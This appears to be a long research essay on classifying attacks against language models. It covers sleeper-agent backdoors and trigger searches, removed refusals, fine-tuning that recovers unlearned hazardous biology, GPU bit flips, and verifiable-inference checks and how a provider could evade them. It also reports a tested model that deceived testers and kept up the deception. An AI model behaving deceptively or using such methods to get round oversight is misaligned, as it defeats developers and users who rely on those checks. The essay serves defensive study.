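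Newer methods narrow the search for a backdoor but do not always find its trigger. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a test of one such method on an open reconstruction of a sleeper agent, whose trigger was a label marking the prompt as from deployment. The method ranked phrases such as "you are now deployed" first, but none of them set off the backdoor. For another model, whose trigger was a passage from *Romeo and Juliet*, it pointed to role-play with archaic characters. An investigator would know roughly where to look but would not have proof that a backdoor existed.

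Reese and colleagues are pessimistic about larger models. Statistical analysis of the weights worked best on small models. Searching for the trigger worked better as models grew but took much more computing. They consider complete removal an unsolved problem, because a defender can't be certain that nothing remains.

The 2024 experiments and those by Hu and colleagues show that a developer can follow an approved process, test the result and still approve a model that doesn't behave as intended. They don't show that backdoors are common, because the researchers planted the backdoors themselves. Matsuoka also warns against treating such demonstrations as evidence that any particular released model is malicious.

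### Whose approval counts

Premise 1 refers to an approved state without specifying who must approve it. In case E, an owner removes the refusals from their own copy of the model. The altered model keeps its integrity by the owner's standard, even though its hash no longer matches the developer's.

The definition of alignment also doesn't settle whether the changed model is aligned, because it covers both developers and rightful users. If the licence allows the change, the owner is a rightful user and the model does what they intend. But it also does what the developer trained it not to do. The model is therefore aligned with the owner's intentions but not the developer's, and an overall verdict depends on whose intentions count.

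Someone may also publish the altered copy. Che and colleagues tested a version of Meta's Llama 3 that another publisher had fine-tuned to comply even with harmful requests. Anyone who downloads it gets an "Uncensored" model, as its name indicates, and can check the file against the new publisher's copy. Whether the file counts as changed depends on which release an analyst treats as the original.

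Users sometimes have a justified complaint about a model that works as its developer intends. Suppose a company trains a shopping assistant to favour its own brand without telling customers. The assistant gives the same slanted advice as the malicious plug-in in case C, and a customer who expected neutral advice has as much reason to complain. Yet an integrity check would find nothing wrong, because the weights are intact and the assistant behaves as its developer intends.

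Other people may be at risk whether or not the model does what its owner wants. If an owner removes a model's refusals to get help with a weapon, the model is aligned with the owner but dangerous to everyone else. *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security* (Qi, Huang and colleagues, 2024) defines safety by the harm a system might do to the outside world, which covers these people in a way that alignment with a particular person's intentions does not. Laws, licences and contracts have to settle whose wishes should prevail, because examining the weights cannot.

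### Approved changes to activations

A developer may add a steering vector to a model to make it behave more safely. The approved state then has to include the vector, as with the steering a user agrees to in case C. Otherwise, a monitor that recomputed the activations would raise an alarm on every request.

A defender may even alter activations to counter an attack. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied models of 1 and 8 billion parameters with a harmless backdoor that made them switch from English to French or German after a fixed trigger. The study split the models' activations into components called features. Removing some of these features could stop the switch and restore the intended behaviour.

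The same study shows why approving a change isn't enough. Some features distinguished triggered prompts from others almost perfectly but did not necessarily control the model's output. If a developer tried to disable the backdoor by changing a feature that did not control the output, the backdoor would still work, even if the change was authorised and applied correctly on every run. A monitor would still confirm that the activations matched the approved values.

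### Misalignment with no attacker

A model can also learn unwanted behaviour from ordinary training. Reese and colleagues describe "natural" Trojans, in which a model learns a misleading shortcut from its data. An image classifier might learn to associate cows with grass because most of its training pictures of cows show them in fields. Nobody planted the shortcut, but an attacker who discovered it could exploit it like a deliberate backdoor.

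*Security Concerns for Large Language Models* treats deception as a risk intrinsic to the model, one that can arise without an outsider tampering with its weights or activations. The survey cites Apollo Research's tests of an early version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, which sometimes acted deceptively and kept up the deception when testers asked about it.

This situation is the hardest for a security taxonomy to handle. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (Lin, Sun and Shroff, 2025) defines a security problem by an asset, an adversary and a vulnerability, and here there is no adversary. There is also no violation under Premise 1, because every step from the data to the finished file had approval. The model could therefore pass every check in a security review.

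### Tampering as a test

Alignment researchers deliberately perform many of the operations that security frameworks list as attacks. Che and colleagues call changes to weights and activations "model tampering", whether or not the changes are authorized. They argue for testing models this way because attackers can tamper with open-weight models, and because tests that use only prompts can underestimate the danger, since they may miss a more harmful prompt. They compare such testing to designing buildings to carry several times their expected load.

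Researchers took an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 and used eight methods to make it forget biology that could help someone cause harm. This gave them 65 models, counting versions from different stages of training. They then tried to recover the knowledge with 11 attacks. Five used prompts, and six changed weights or activations.

The best forgetting method cut the model's score on multiple-choice questions about the subject from 70% to 26%, close to guessing.

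| Condition | Score |
|---|---|
| Original model | 70% |
| After the forgetting method | 26% |
| After the best prompt attack | 28% |
| After the best tampering attack | 66% |

Most of the knowledge was recoverable, although a developer who tested this model only with prompts would have concluded that it was gone. One method was more resistant to recovery, limiting the score to 36%, but it impaired the model's ability to write fluently.

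Tampering also helped predict how well models would withstand prompt attacks. On 64 of the 65 models, the better of two fine-tuning attacks recovered at least as much as the best prompt attack. The UK AI Security Institute then supplied attacks that most of the research team had not seen, and the pattern held for 60 of the 65.

This is consistent with the warning from Mishra and colleagues that a successful steering attack doesn't show that a prompt could do the same. A model that withstands tampering will probably withstand prompts, but a model that fails may still resist every prompt anyone finds, as the one produced by the best forgetting method did. The evidence is limited to versions of one small model, and a separate test of refusals included only nine models, too few to establish a reliable correlation.

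As in case E, the same change to the same weights can be an attack or not, depending on who makes it. An evaluator would be helping the developer find out what the model can do, while a thief might be preparing to use the model.

### Should security and alignment share a vocabulary?

One could accept all this and still conclude that AI safety and AI security should keep separate terms. Lin, Sun and Shroff propose dividing the fields by intent, with safety covering accidental harm, including misalignment, and security covering deliberate attacks. *Security-First AI* (2025) draws a similar line. The fields need different tools, and a clear boundary helps funders and regulators direct their efforts.

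Lin, Sun and Shroff illustrate this with a message that Alice sends to Bob. A simple checksum detects accidental corruption on the way, but defeating a deliberate forger requires cryptography and a secret key. Both tools test only whether Bob received what Alice sent, so the message passes even if Alice wrote the wrong thing. In much the same way, a misaligned model passes an integrity check if it is unchanged since the developer trained it.

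Dividing problems by intent also requires knowing the intent, and an analyst who finds a strange hidden behaviour may be unable to tell a planted backdoor from a natural one. If each team handles only its own kind of problem, neither might take the report until someone establishes the cause. Separate definitions are still worth keeping, as long as both teams can record the same finding. Lin, Sun and Shroff themselves discuss a move towards unified risk management, and Qi and colleagues argue that risk management must explicitly include both sets of objectives.

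### Do existing frameworks already cover alignment?

NIST's taxonomy partly bridges the two fields. Its misuse category covers an owner who removes refusals by any method, and its poisoning entries cover a backdoor planted through training data. But it lists "misaligned outputs" as a way for attackers to violate integrity, and Vassilev and colleagues exclude design flaws that cause failures "outside the context of adversarial use". The taxonomy therefore intentionally leaves out a model that deceives its testers without any attacker.

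This limit is reasonable for a catalogue of attacks. It becomes a problem only if a team finds no matching entry and takes that as evidence that the model is aligned.

Frameworks that cover both security and safety are a more serious answer. Cisco's, published in December 2025, lists 19 attacker objectives, 40 techniques, 112 subtechniques and 25 types of harmful content. Chang and colleagues define AI safety partly as behaviour "in alignment with human values", and they recognise that a model can produce harmful content without an attack. A team could record that a model gave unauthorised medical advice or made up facts, whatever the cause.

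The safety half of Cisco's framework covers what a model produces more fully than how it behaves. It has entries for hate speech and misinformation, but none for an agent that hides its mistakes from a tester. The "Scams and Deception" entry doesn't fit because Cisco lists it as a type of harmful content. The framework also assigns all 25 content types identifiers under "Harmful / Misleading / Inaccurate Content", one of its 19 objectives, which it defines as attackers' goals. A company using these identifiers would therefore record an invented fact under an attacker's goal, even if nobody had prompted the model to invent it.

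The framework covers changes to a model's internals unevenly. It has entries for backdoors and poisoned weights, but no identifier mentions activations. Chang and colleagues suggest that manipulating a model's internal representations could help control harmful content. This is approved steering that a developer might use, but they don't say how a team should distinguish it from an attack that uses the same technique.

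Cisco could fix much of this, since Chang and colleagues expect to keep revising the framework. An entry for misaligned behaviour without an attacker would give teams somewhere to record it, but it would not supply the specification that is missing according to premise 3. An analyst assessing the shopping assistant that favours its developer's brand would still have to decide whether to check it against the developer's intention or the customer's.

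## Which distinctions a better taxonomy needs

Cases A to E differ in six ways that could matter to a defender:

1. Where the change lies: the program, the stored weights, the loaded weights or the activations.
2. How it got there: through an input, a component that someone shipped, access to the running system, or a hardware fault.
3. Whether it outlasts a restart.
4. Whether it affects all inputs or only those with a trigger.
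5. Whose authority it breaches: the operator's, or only the developer's.
6. Which property the system loses: the artifact's identity (its files match the approved ones), faithful execution (the installed components run as written) or intended behaviour.

An attack can destroy more than one property. If someone alters a file during download, the file no longer matches the publisher's copy and probably misbehaves too. The analyst records whichever lost property comes first in the order given, which here is identity.

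Every label takes time to apply and gives analysts another chance to disagree. A reasonable test is to include a distinction only if two attacks that are alike in every other respect need different defences (prevention, detection or repair). *A Taxonomy of Computer Program Security Flaws, with Examples* (Landwehr, Bull and colleagues, 1994) is a precedent. It records how and when each of 50 flaws entered a system and where it appeared, and aims to include only categories that might help someone find or prevent flaws. The test proposed here is stricter and is not an established method.

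### Earlier attempts

Taxonomies of attacks on neural networks once had two phases, training and use. *Hardware Trojan Attacks on Neural Networks* (Clements and Lao, 2018) added a production phase between them, when a manufacturer turns a trained network into a chip. A dishonest manufacturer could alter the circuits so that a chosen input produces a wrong answer, without changing any weights. In experiments on networks that read handwritten digits, this required altering an average of only 0.03% of the neurons in one layer, and the test data did not reveal the change.

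The new phase records when an attack happens but not what it changes. Clements and Lao acknowledge that the same manufacturer could alter the weights instead. Both attacks would belong to the production phase. They describe attacks in the use phase as exploiting a trained model's flaws without tampering with the network, but they also put fault injection there, which does tamper with it. Case B, bit flips in GPU memory, would therefore be grouped with attacks that only send unusual inputs.

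*Michscan* (Paul and Zuzak, 2025) divides integrity attacks into Trojans, poisoning and fault injection, and defines all three as attempts to modify a model's parameters. An attack that changes only activations therefore fits none of them. The categories also overlap, because "Trojan" describes an effect (the model misbehaves on a trigger), "poisoning" a method (retraining on malicious data) and "fault injection" a physical route of attack. Someone who retrains a model on malicious data to give it a trigger has carried out both a Trojan attack and a poisoning attack.

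The split mattered little for the defence Paul and Zuzak tested. They measured the power a small processor used while running a model and compared it with a recording made before deployment. Across 1,600 test cases on four small models, the method detected every change of all three kinds from five runs of the model, with no false alarms. Users of a cloud service can't measure its power use this way, so the method doesn't currently help them.

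*BackdoorLLM* (2024) gives attacks on activations (hidden states) their own category, beside data poisoning, weight poisoning and attacks on a model's written reasoning. *On the Privacy of LLMs* (2026) repeats this division. The division covers only backdoors, and two of its four categories may describe different steps of one attack, because data poisoning works by changing the weights.

All these schemes mix answers to different questions in a single list. Landwehr and colleagues avoided this by recording every flaw under each of their questions. A better taxonomy can do the same by recording every attack under each of the six distinctions.

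### Testing the six distinctions

Location passes the test because it affects how an operator can detect and repair the damage. Suppose Rowhammer flips a bit in a loaded weight on one server and in a cached activation on another. Every request to the second server opens with the same text, so each one reuses the damaged activation. The attacks differ only in what they changed. An operator can compare the weight with the approved file and reload it. The cached activation has no approved file, so the operator needs something like the checksum that Yamamoto and Matsuura propose, which the server computes when it fills the cache and verifies before reuse. If the checksum doesn't match, the server discards the cached activations and recomputes them from the weights.

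Reloading the weights would not correct the cache, and the cache's checksum would not detect a damaged weight. In tests by Yamamoto and Matsuura, the checksum caught all 120 injected bit flips and caused no measurable slowdown when the server handled one request at a time. The vLLM maintainers declined the patch because they considered the attack implausible in current deployments.

A taxonomy also needs to distinguish how a change was made, because the defenses differ. A bit flip and an intruder with write access to GPU memory could both put the same wrong value in the same weight. Error-correcting memory (ECC) may detect the bit flip, because the stored bits no longer match their error-correction code. It would not detect the intruder's change, because the hardware computes a new code for each value written. Stopping the intruder takes access controls and software patches.

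A better taxonomy doesn't need to separate attacks that survive a restart from those that don't. An intruder might attach a steering vector to a running server, where a restart removes it, or might also add it to the start-up settings so that it returns. But the second attack also alters a stored settings file, so the two already differ in which property the system loses. A damaged cache entry in GPU memory and one saved to disk are more alike in other respects, but checking entries before reuse deals with both.

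It is more useful to classify changes by whether they outlast a single request than by whether they survive a restart. *FATCAT* (Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues, 2026), which used electromagnetic pulses to stop small language models from refusing harmful requests, distinguishes faults that last for one run of the model from those that last until someone reloads it. A pulse during loading can leave a wrong weight in memory, whereas a pulse while the processor reads a weight can corrupt that reading alone. Both faults disappear at a restart, and neither changes the file on disk. But checking the memory afterwards would reveal only the wrong weight, and detecting a bad reading requires checking the computation itself.

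The difference between all inputs and triggered ones affects how well testing works. Le Merrer and Trédan (2019), in *TamperNN*, send a deployed model test inputs whose correct answers they already know. If each input has a chance p of revealing a change, and the chances are independent, then s inputs reveal it with probability

1 − (1 − p)^s

Suppose each randomly chosen test input has probability p of revealing a change to the model. For a 99% chance of detecting the change, a tester needs 7 inputs if p is one half and 459 if p is 1 in 100. If only a secret phrase sets off the change and p is 1 in a billion, the tester needs about 4.6 billion. A buyer can therefore use a short test to expose a model file that performs badly everywhere. If the file has a well-hidden trigger, the buyer has to search for the trigger or limit what the model can do.

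A better taxonomy needs to distinguish attackers by their authority, because people with different rights can perform the same act. Horvath and colleagues consider a locked device whose attacker may be either its holder or a third party. A locked room would protect the device from a visitor but not from its holder, who has the key, so the manufacturer must build protection against the holder into the device. Le Merrer and Trédan count any change to the weights as an attack if neither the model's creator nor its operator made it. This definition includes authority, but it doesn't settle cases where the creator and operator disagree, such as case E, where an owner removes a model's refusals.

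*What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (Liu and Tsai, 2026) provides the pair of cases for the last distinction. A model's developer often signs the full-precision weights, and someone else converts them into a smaller, quantised file for other people to run. A dishonest converter could alter the weights, or an honest one could start from weights that were already malicious. Either way, the user receives a bad weight file by the same route. If the conversion is exactly repeatable, rebuilding the file from the signed weights exposes a dishonest converter. If the source weights were malicious, rebuilding only confirms that the converter did the job properly, so the user has to test the model's behaviour or restrict what it can do.

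Faithful execution also needs its own category. *Hollow-LLM Attack* (2026) shows that a provider can give a valid proof of having run a large model even though most of the weights have no real effect on the output and the provider computes only a much smaller model.

| Distinction | Closest published source | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Where the change lies | Landwehr and colleagues, for ordinary software | Keep |
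| How it got there | Landwehr and colleagues; Clements and Lao for manufacturing | Keep |
| Whether it outlasts a restart | ATLAS's meaning of persistence | Replace with "outlasts a single request", from Horvath and colleagues |
| All inputs or triggered ones | Paul and Zuzak, in their definition of Trojans | Keep |
| Whose authority it breaches | Le Merrer and Trédan | Keep |
| Which property the system loses | Liu and Tsai, for identity and behaviour | Keep; the three-way division is a proposal |

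### Cases A to E under the six labels

| Case | Where | How | Outlasts one request? | Which inputs | Whose authority | Property lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: poisoned weight file | Stored weights | Shipped component | Yes | Those with the trigger | Operator's | Intended behaviour |
| B: bit flips in GPU memory | Loaded weights | Hardware fault | Yes | Nearly all | Operator's | Faithful execution |
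| C: steering plug-in | Activations | Shipped component | Yes | Requests for shopping advice | Operator's | Intended behaviour |
| D: text that wipes memory | None | Input | No | Those with the text | Operator's | Intended behaviour |
| E: removed refusals | Stored weights or activations | Access to the system | Yes | Harmful requests | Developer's | Identity if the weights change, otherwise intended behaviour |

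Cases A and C differ only in where the backdoor is. The user in case C can remove the plug-in, whereas the backdoor in case A is spread through the same weights that make the model useful.

In Case C, the plug-in does more than its documentation describes, so intended behaviour is lost. Execution is still faithful because the plug-in runs exactly as its publisher wrote it.

Cases D and E also fit awkwardly. Case D is an input attack and has no location, so a complete scheme needs "none" as a fifth answer for location. In case E, "access to the running system" has to include access to the disk that holds the weight file. An analyst also has to read E's identity entry together with its authority entry, because the identity entry alone would lead them to recommend signing the file, which is useless when the owner wants the altered version.

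### Matching defences to locations

Signing protects stored weights if people run the file the developer signed, but many don't. Liu and Tsai examined 198 popular repositories of quantised models on Hugging Face, and none recorded everything needed to rebuild its file exactly. The file format has no field for the build environment, such as the compiler and its settings. Exact rebuilding is still often possible. For four repositories that disclosed their other inputs, Liu and Tsai rebuilt seven of eight files bit for bit after supplying two missing details. Until publishers record such details, a signature on a quantised file can show who published it but not whether it was faithfully made from the developer's weights.

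Loaded weights still need protection after the file check. ECC on the workstation GPUs in the GPUThor study appears to protect data in blocks of 16 bytes. It can detect two flipped bits in a block but not repair them, and it can miss three. With ECC off, Lin and colleagues found 387 places across four GPUs where two bits flipped within one block, and two places where three did. A detected error can still cause harm, because the GPU keeps running for about 10 milliseconds before it stops, and a program can use the bad data in that time. *BARE-AI* also lists clusters and bursts of flips among the patterns that can get past simple error correction.

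An operator can repeatedly compare the weights in memory with an approved copy. With hourly checks, a wrong weight will stay in use for half an hour on average. A customer without access to the memory can't do this, but could send test inputs as Le Merrer and Trédan do.

Activations have no approved copy to compare against, so defenders need a way to check the computation. Verifiable inference methods let a customer or auditor confirm that a provider ran the agreed model on the agreed input. The obvious method is to repeat the run. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) reports predicting outputs exactly on four types of NVIDIA GPU. The verifier has to know the hardware, the software versions, the weights, how the GPUs shared the work and how many requests the server processed together. Only the number of requests changes during use, and recording it adds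 one number per forward pass. Exact prediction removes the error tolerance that could hide a small change, but the verifier still needs enough computing power to run the model.

Checking a sample of the computation takes less work than checking all of it. In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026), the provider first commits to its weights and activations with a short code that prevents it from substituting other values later. The verifier then picks a path through the network and recomputes each activation on that path from the committed weights and the activations that feed into it.

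For example, the one-output layer with weights of 2 and −1 and inputs of 3 and 4 should output 2, but the attacker wants it to output 10.

| What the attacker does | What the verifier computes | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Adds 8 to the result | 2×3 − 1×4 = 2 | Mismatch with 10 |
| Uses a weight of 1 instead of −1 | 2×3 − 1×4 = 2, with the committed weight | Mismatch with 10 |
| Changes the first input from 3 to 7 | 2×7 − 1×4 = 10 | Check passes |

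A customer who sent 3 can still catch the last change by comparing the recorded input with what they sent. That comparison would not help in case D, because the hostile text is part of the input.

### TensorCommitments

*TensorCommitments* (Baser, Sadeghi and colleagues, 2026) presents a system of this kind for large language models. In its example, a hospital sends a patient's record to a medical model on someone else's servers. The hospital can't afford to run the model again, but a forged diagnosis would be disastrous. The provider, or someone who has broken into its servers, may alter the weights, the activations or the prompt, or secretly run a cheaper model.

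Baser and colleagues imitated tampering with weights by adding random noise to a layer, scaled to the normal variation of its weights. They describe the same method for activations. They also made small edits to prompts, such as swapping a name or reversing a negation. They designed these attacks to leave the last layer's activations almost unchanged because TOPLOC, an earlier detection method, checks only those activations.

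The provider's server runs the model and commits to its activations. The verifier chooses which layers to check only after this commitment, so the provider can't adapt its activations to that choice. The server then supplies the requested values with proofs that they belong to the commitment, and the verifier recomputes some of them from the approved weights, allowing small differences.

On a 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, an answer took 10.165 seconds without checking. The table compares the system with TOPLOC and with zkLLM, which proves every operation.

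| Method | Attacks detected | Provider's added time | Verifier's time | Verifier's GPU memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | 100% | 803 seconds | 3.95 seconds | None |
| TOPLOC | 82.59% | 0.141 seconds | 0.081 seconds | 71 GB |
| TensorCommitments | 96.02% | 0.099 seconds | 0.012 seconds | None |

TensorCommitments added 0.97% to the provider's time, and verification took 0.12% as long as generating the answer. Detection on three newer models ranged from 94.86% to 96.34%, and the method added less than 1% to the provider's time for each. It improved on TOPLOC most for altered prompts, by 48%, compared with 12% for noise.

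These detection rates apply to attacks that the researchers designed, and a provider who knows the checking policy can evade detection more often. If the verifier always checks the layers that seem most important, the provider can escape notice by making every change elsewhere, but only 3.98% of attacks then both escape and alter the output. If the verifier chooses layers at random, fewer attacks escape (19.82%), but a larger share of all attacks both escape and alter the output (10.62%). A hospital that cares only about wrong diagnoses might therefore prefer to check the fixed layers, while an auditor looking for any tampering would do better with random checks.

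A failed check shows that a value is wrong but not why. A changed weight and a changed activation can cause the same mismatch, as in the one-output layer. The distinction between loaded weights and activations therefore matters less for detection than the Rowhammer pair suggests, though the operator still has to know which one to repair.

Verifiable inference doesn't solve case C. The check passes if the approved computation includes the plug-in, and leaving plug-ins out of the approved computation makes legitimate ones fail too.

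### The cost of six labels

Six independent labels give 4 × 4 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 3 = 384 combinations, not counting the extra "none" for input attacks. At least 48 are impossible, because a change to the stored weights can't disappear after one request. Many others would stay empty for years. In *Talk is (Not) Cheap*, 106 of the 507 types are placeholders that the researchers added by reasoning about possible threats.

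An analyst would answer six questions, choosing from 17 possible answers in all, rather than search through 384 cells. Disagreement between analysts is a greater problem. If two analysts agree on each answer 95% of the time, and their disagreements are independent, they will agree on all six only about 74% of the time (0.95⁶). At 90% agreement per answer, that falls to 53%.

Location and route are enough to tell cases A to E apart, so analysts don't have to use all six labels at once. If two analysts agreed on each label 95% of the time, they would agree on both about 90% of the time. A company could record these two labels for every attack and add the others when it chooses defences. In case A, however, it would need the property label early, because with only location and route, a file hash would still look like the obvious defence.

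### A smaller repair

Three additions to the existing frameworks would close the largest gaps at much less cost:

1. ATLAS could add a technique for tampering with a running model, covering its loaded weights, program and activations.
2. NIST could add "runtime control" to its list of attackers' capabilities, meaning the ability to change any of these while the model is in service.
3. Teams that use STRIDE could draw one "internal state" element inside the model's process and treat it as a data store.

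The ATLAS addition would probably help most. MITRE could list the technique under Impact, where an analyst would look for damage from a bit flip, and link defences to it. For case C, the analyst could use Unsafe AI Artifacts to record the plug-in's arrival and the new technique to record its effect on the activations. Researchers who use ATLAS to classify attacks on decoy servers, as in *OllamaDrama* (2026), could also use the new technique to record such tampering if they saw it.

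NIST's addition would be less useful on its own. It would describe what the attackers in cases B and C can do, but the index would still have no suitable class of attack on a deployed language model, so readers would have no defences to look up. NIST would also have to change its definition of model poisoning or add a class for tampering after deployment.

The STRIDE element would prompt an analyst to consider tampering with activations, and the analyst wouldn't have to draw an arrow between every pair of layers. The element would help in case B only if the analyst also asked what else could access that memory.

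| Case | What the repair adds | What it still misses |
|---|---|---|
| A | Nothing | A file hash remains the obvious defence, even when the publisher is the attacker |
| B | A place for the changed weight | Whether a hardware fault or an intruder changed it |
| C | A place for the changed activations | Whether the user agreed to the change |
| D | Nothing | NIST's lack of an exact class for hostile text that contains no instructions |
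| E | A place for steering, if the analyst counts it as an attack | Whose authority the owner breached |

The gap in case B is the easiest to close. MITRE could divide the new technique into sub-techniques for hardware faults, writes by an intruder and components that the user installed, each with its own defences. The gaps in cases C and E are harder to close because no description of the technical change can show what the user agreed to or whose wishes should prevail. An analyst would have to record that separately, perhaps by noting who approved the model's current state and what they approved.
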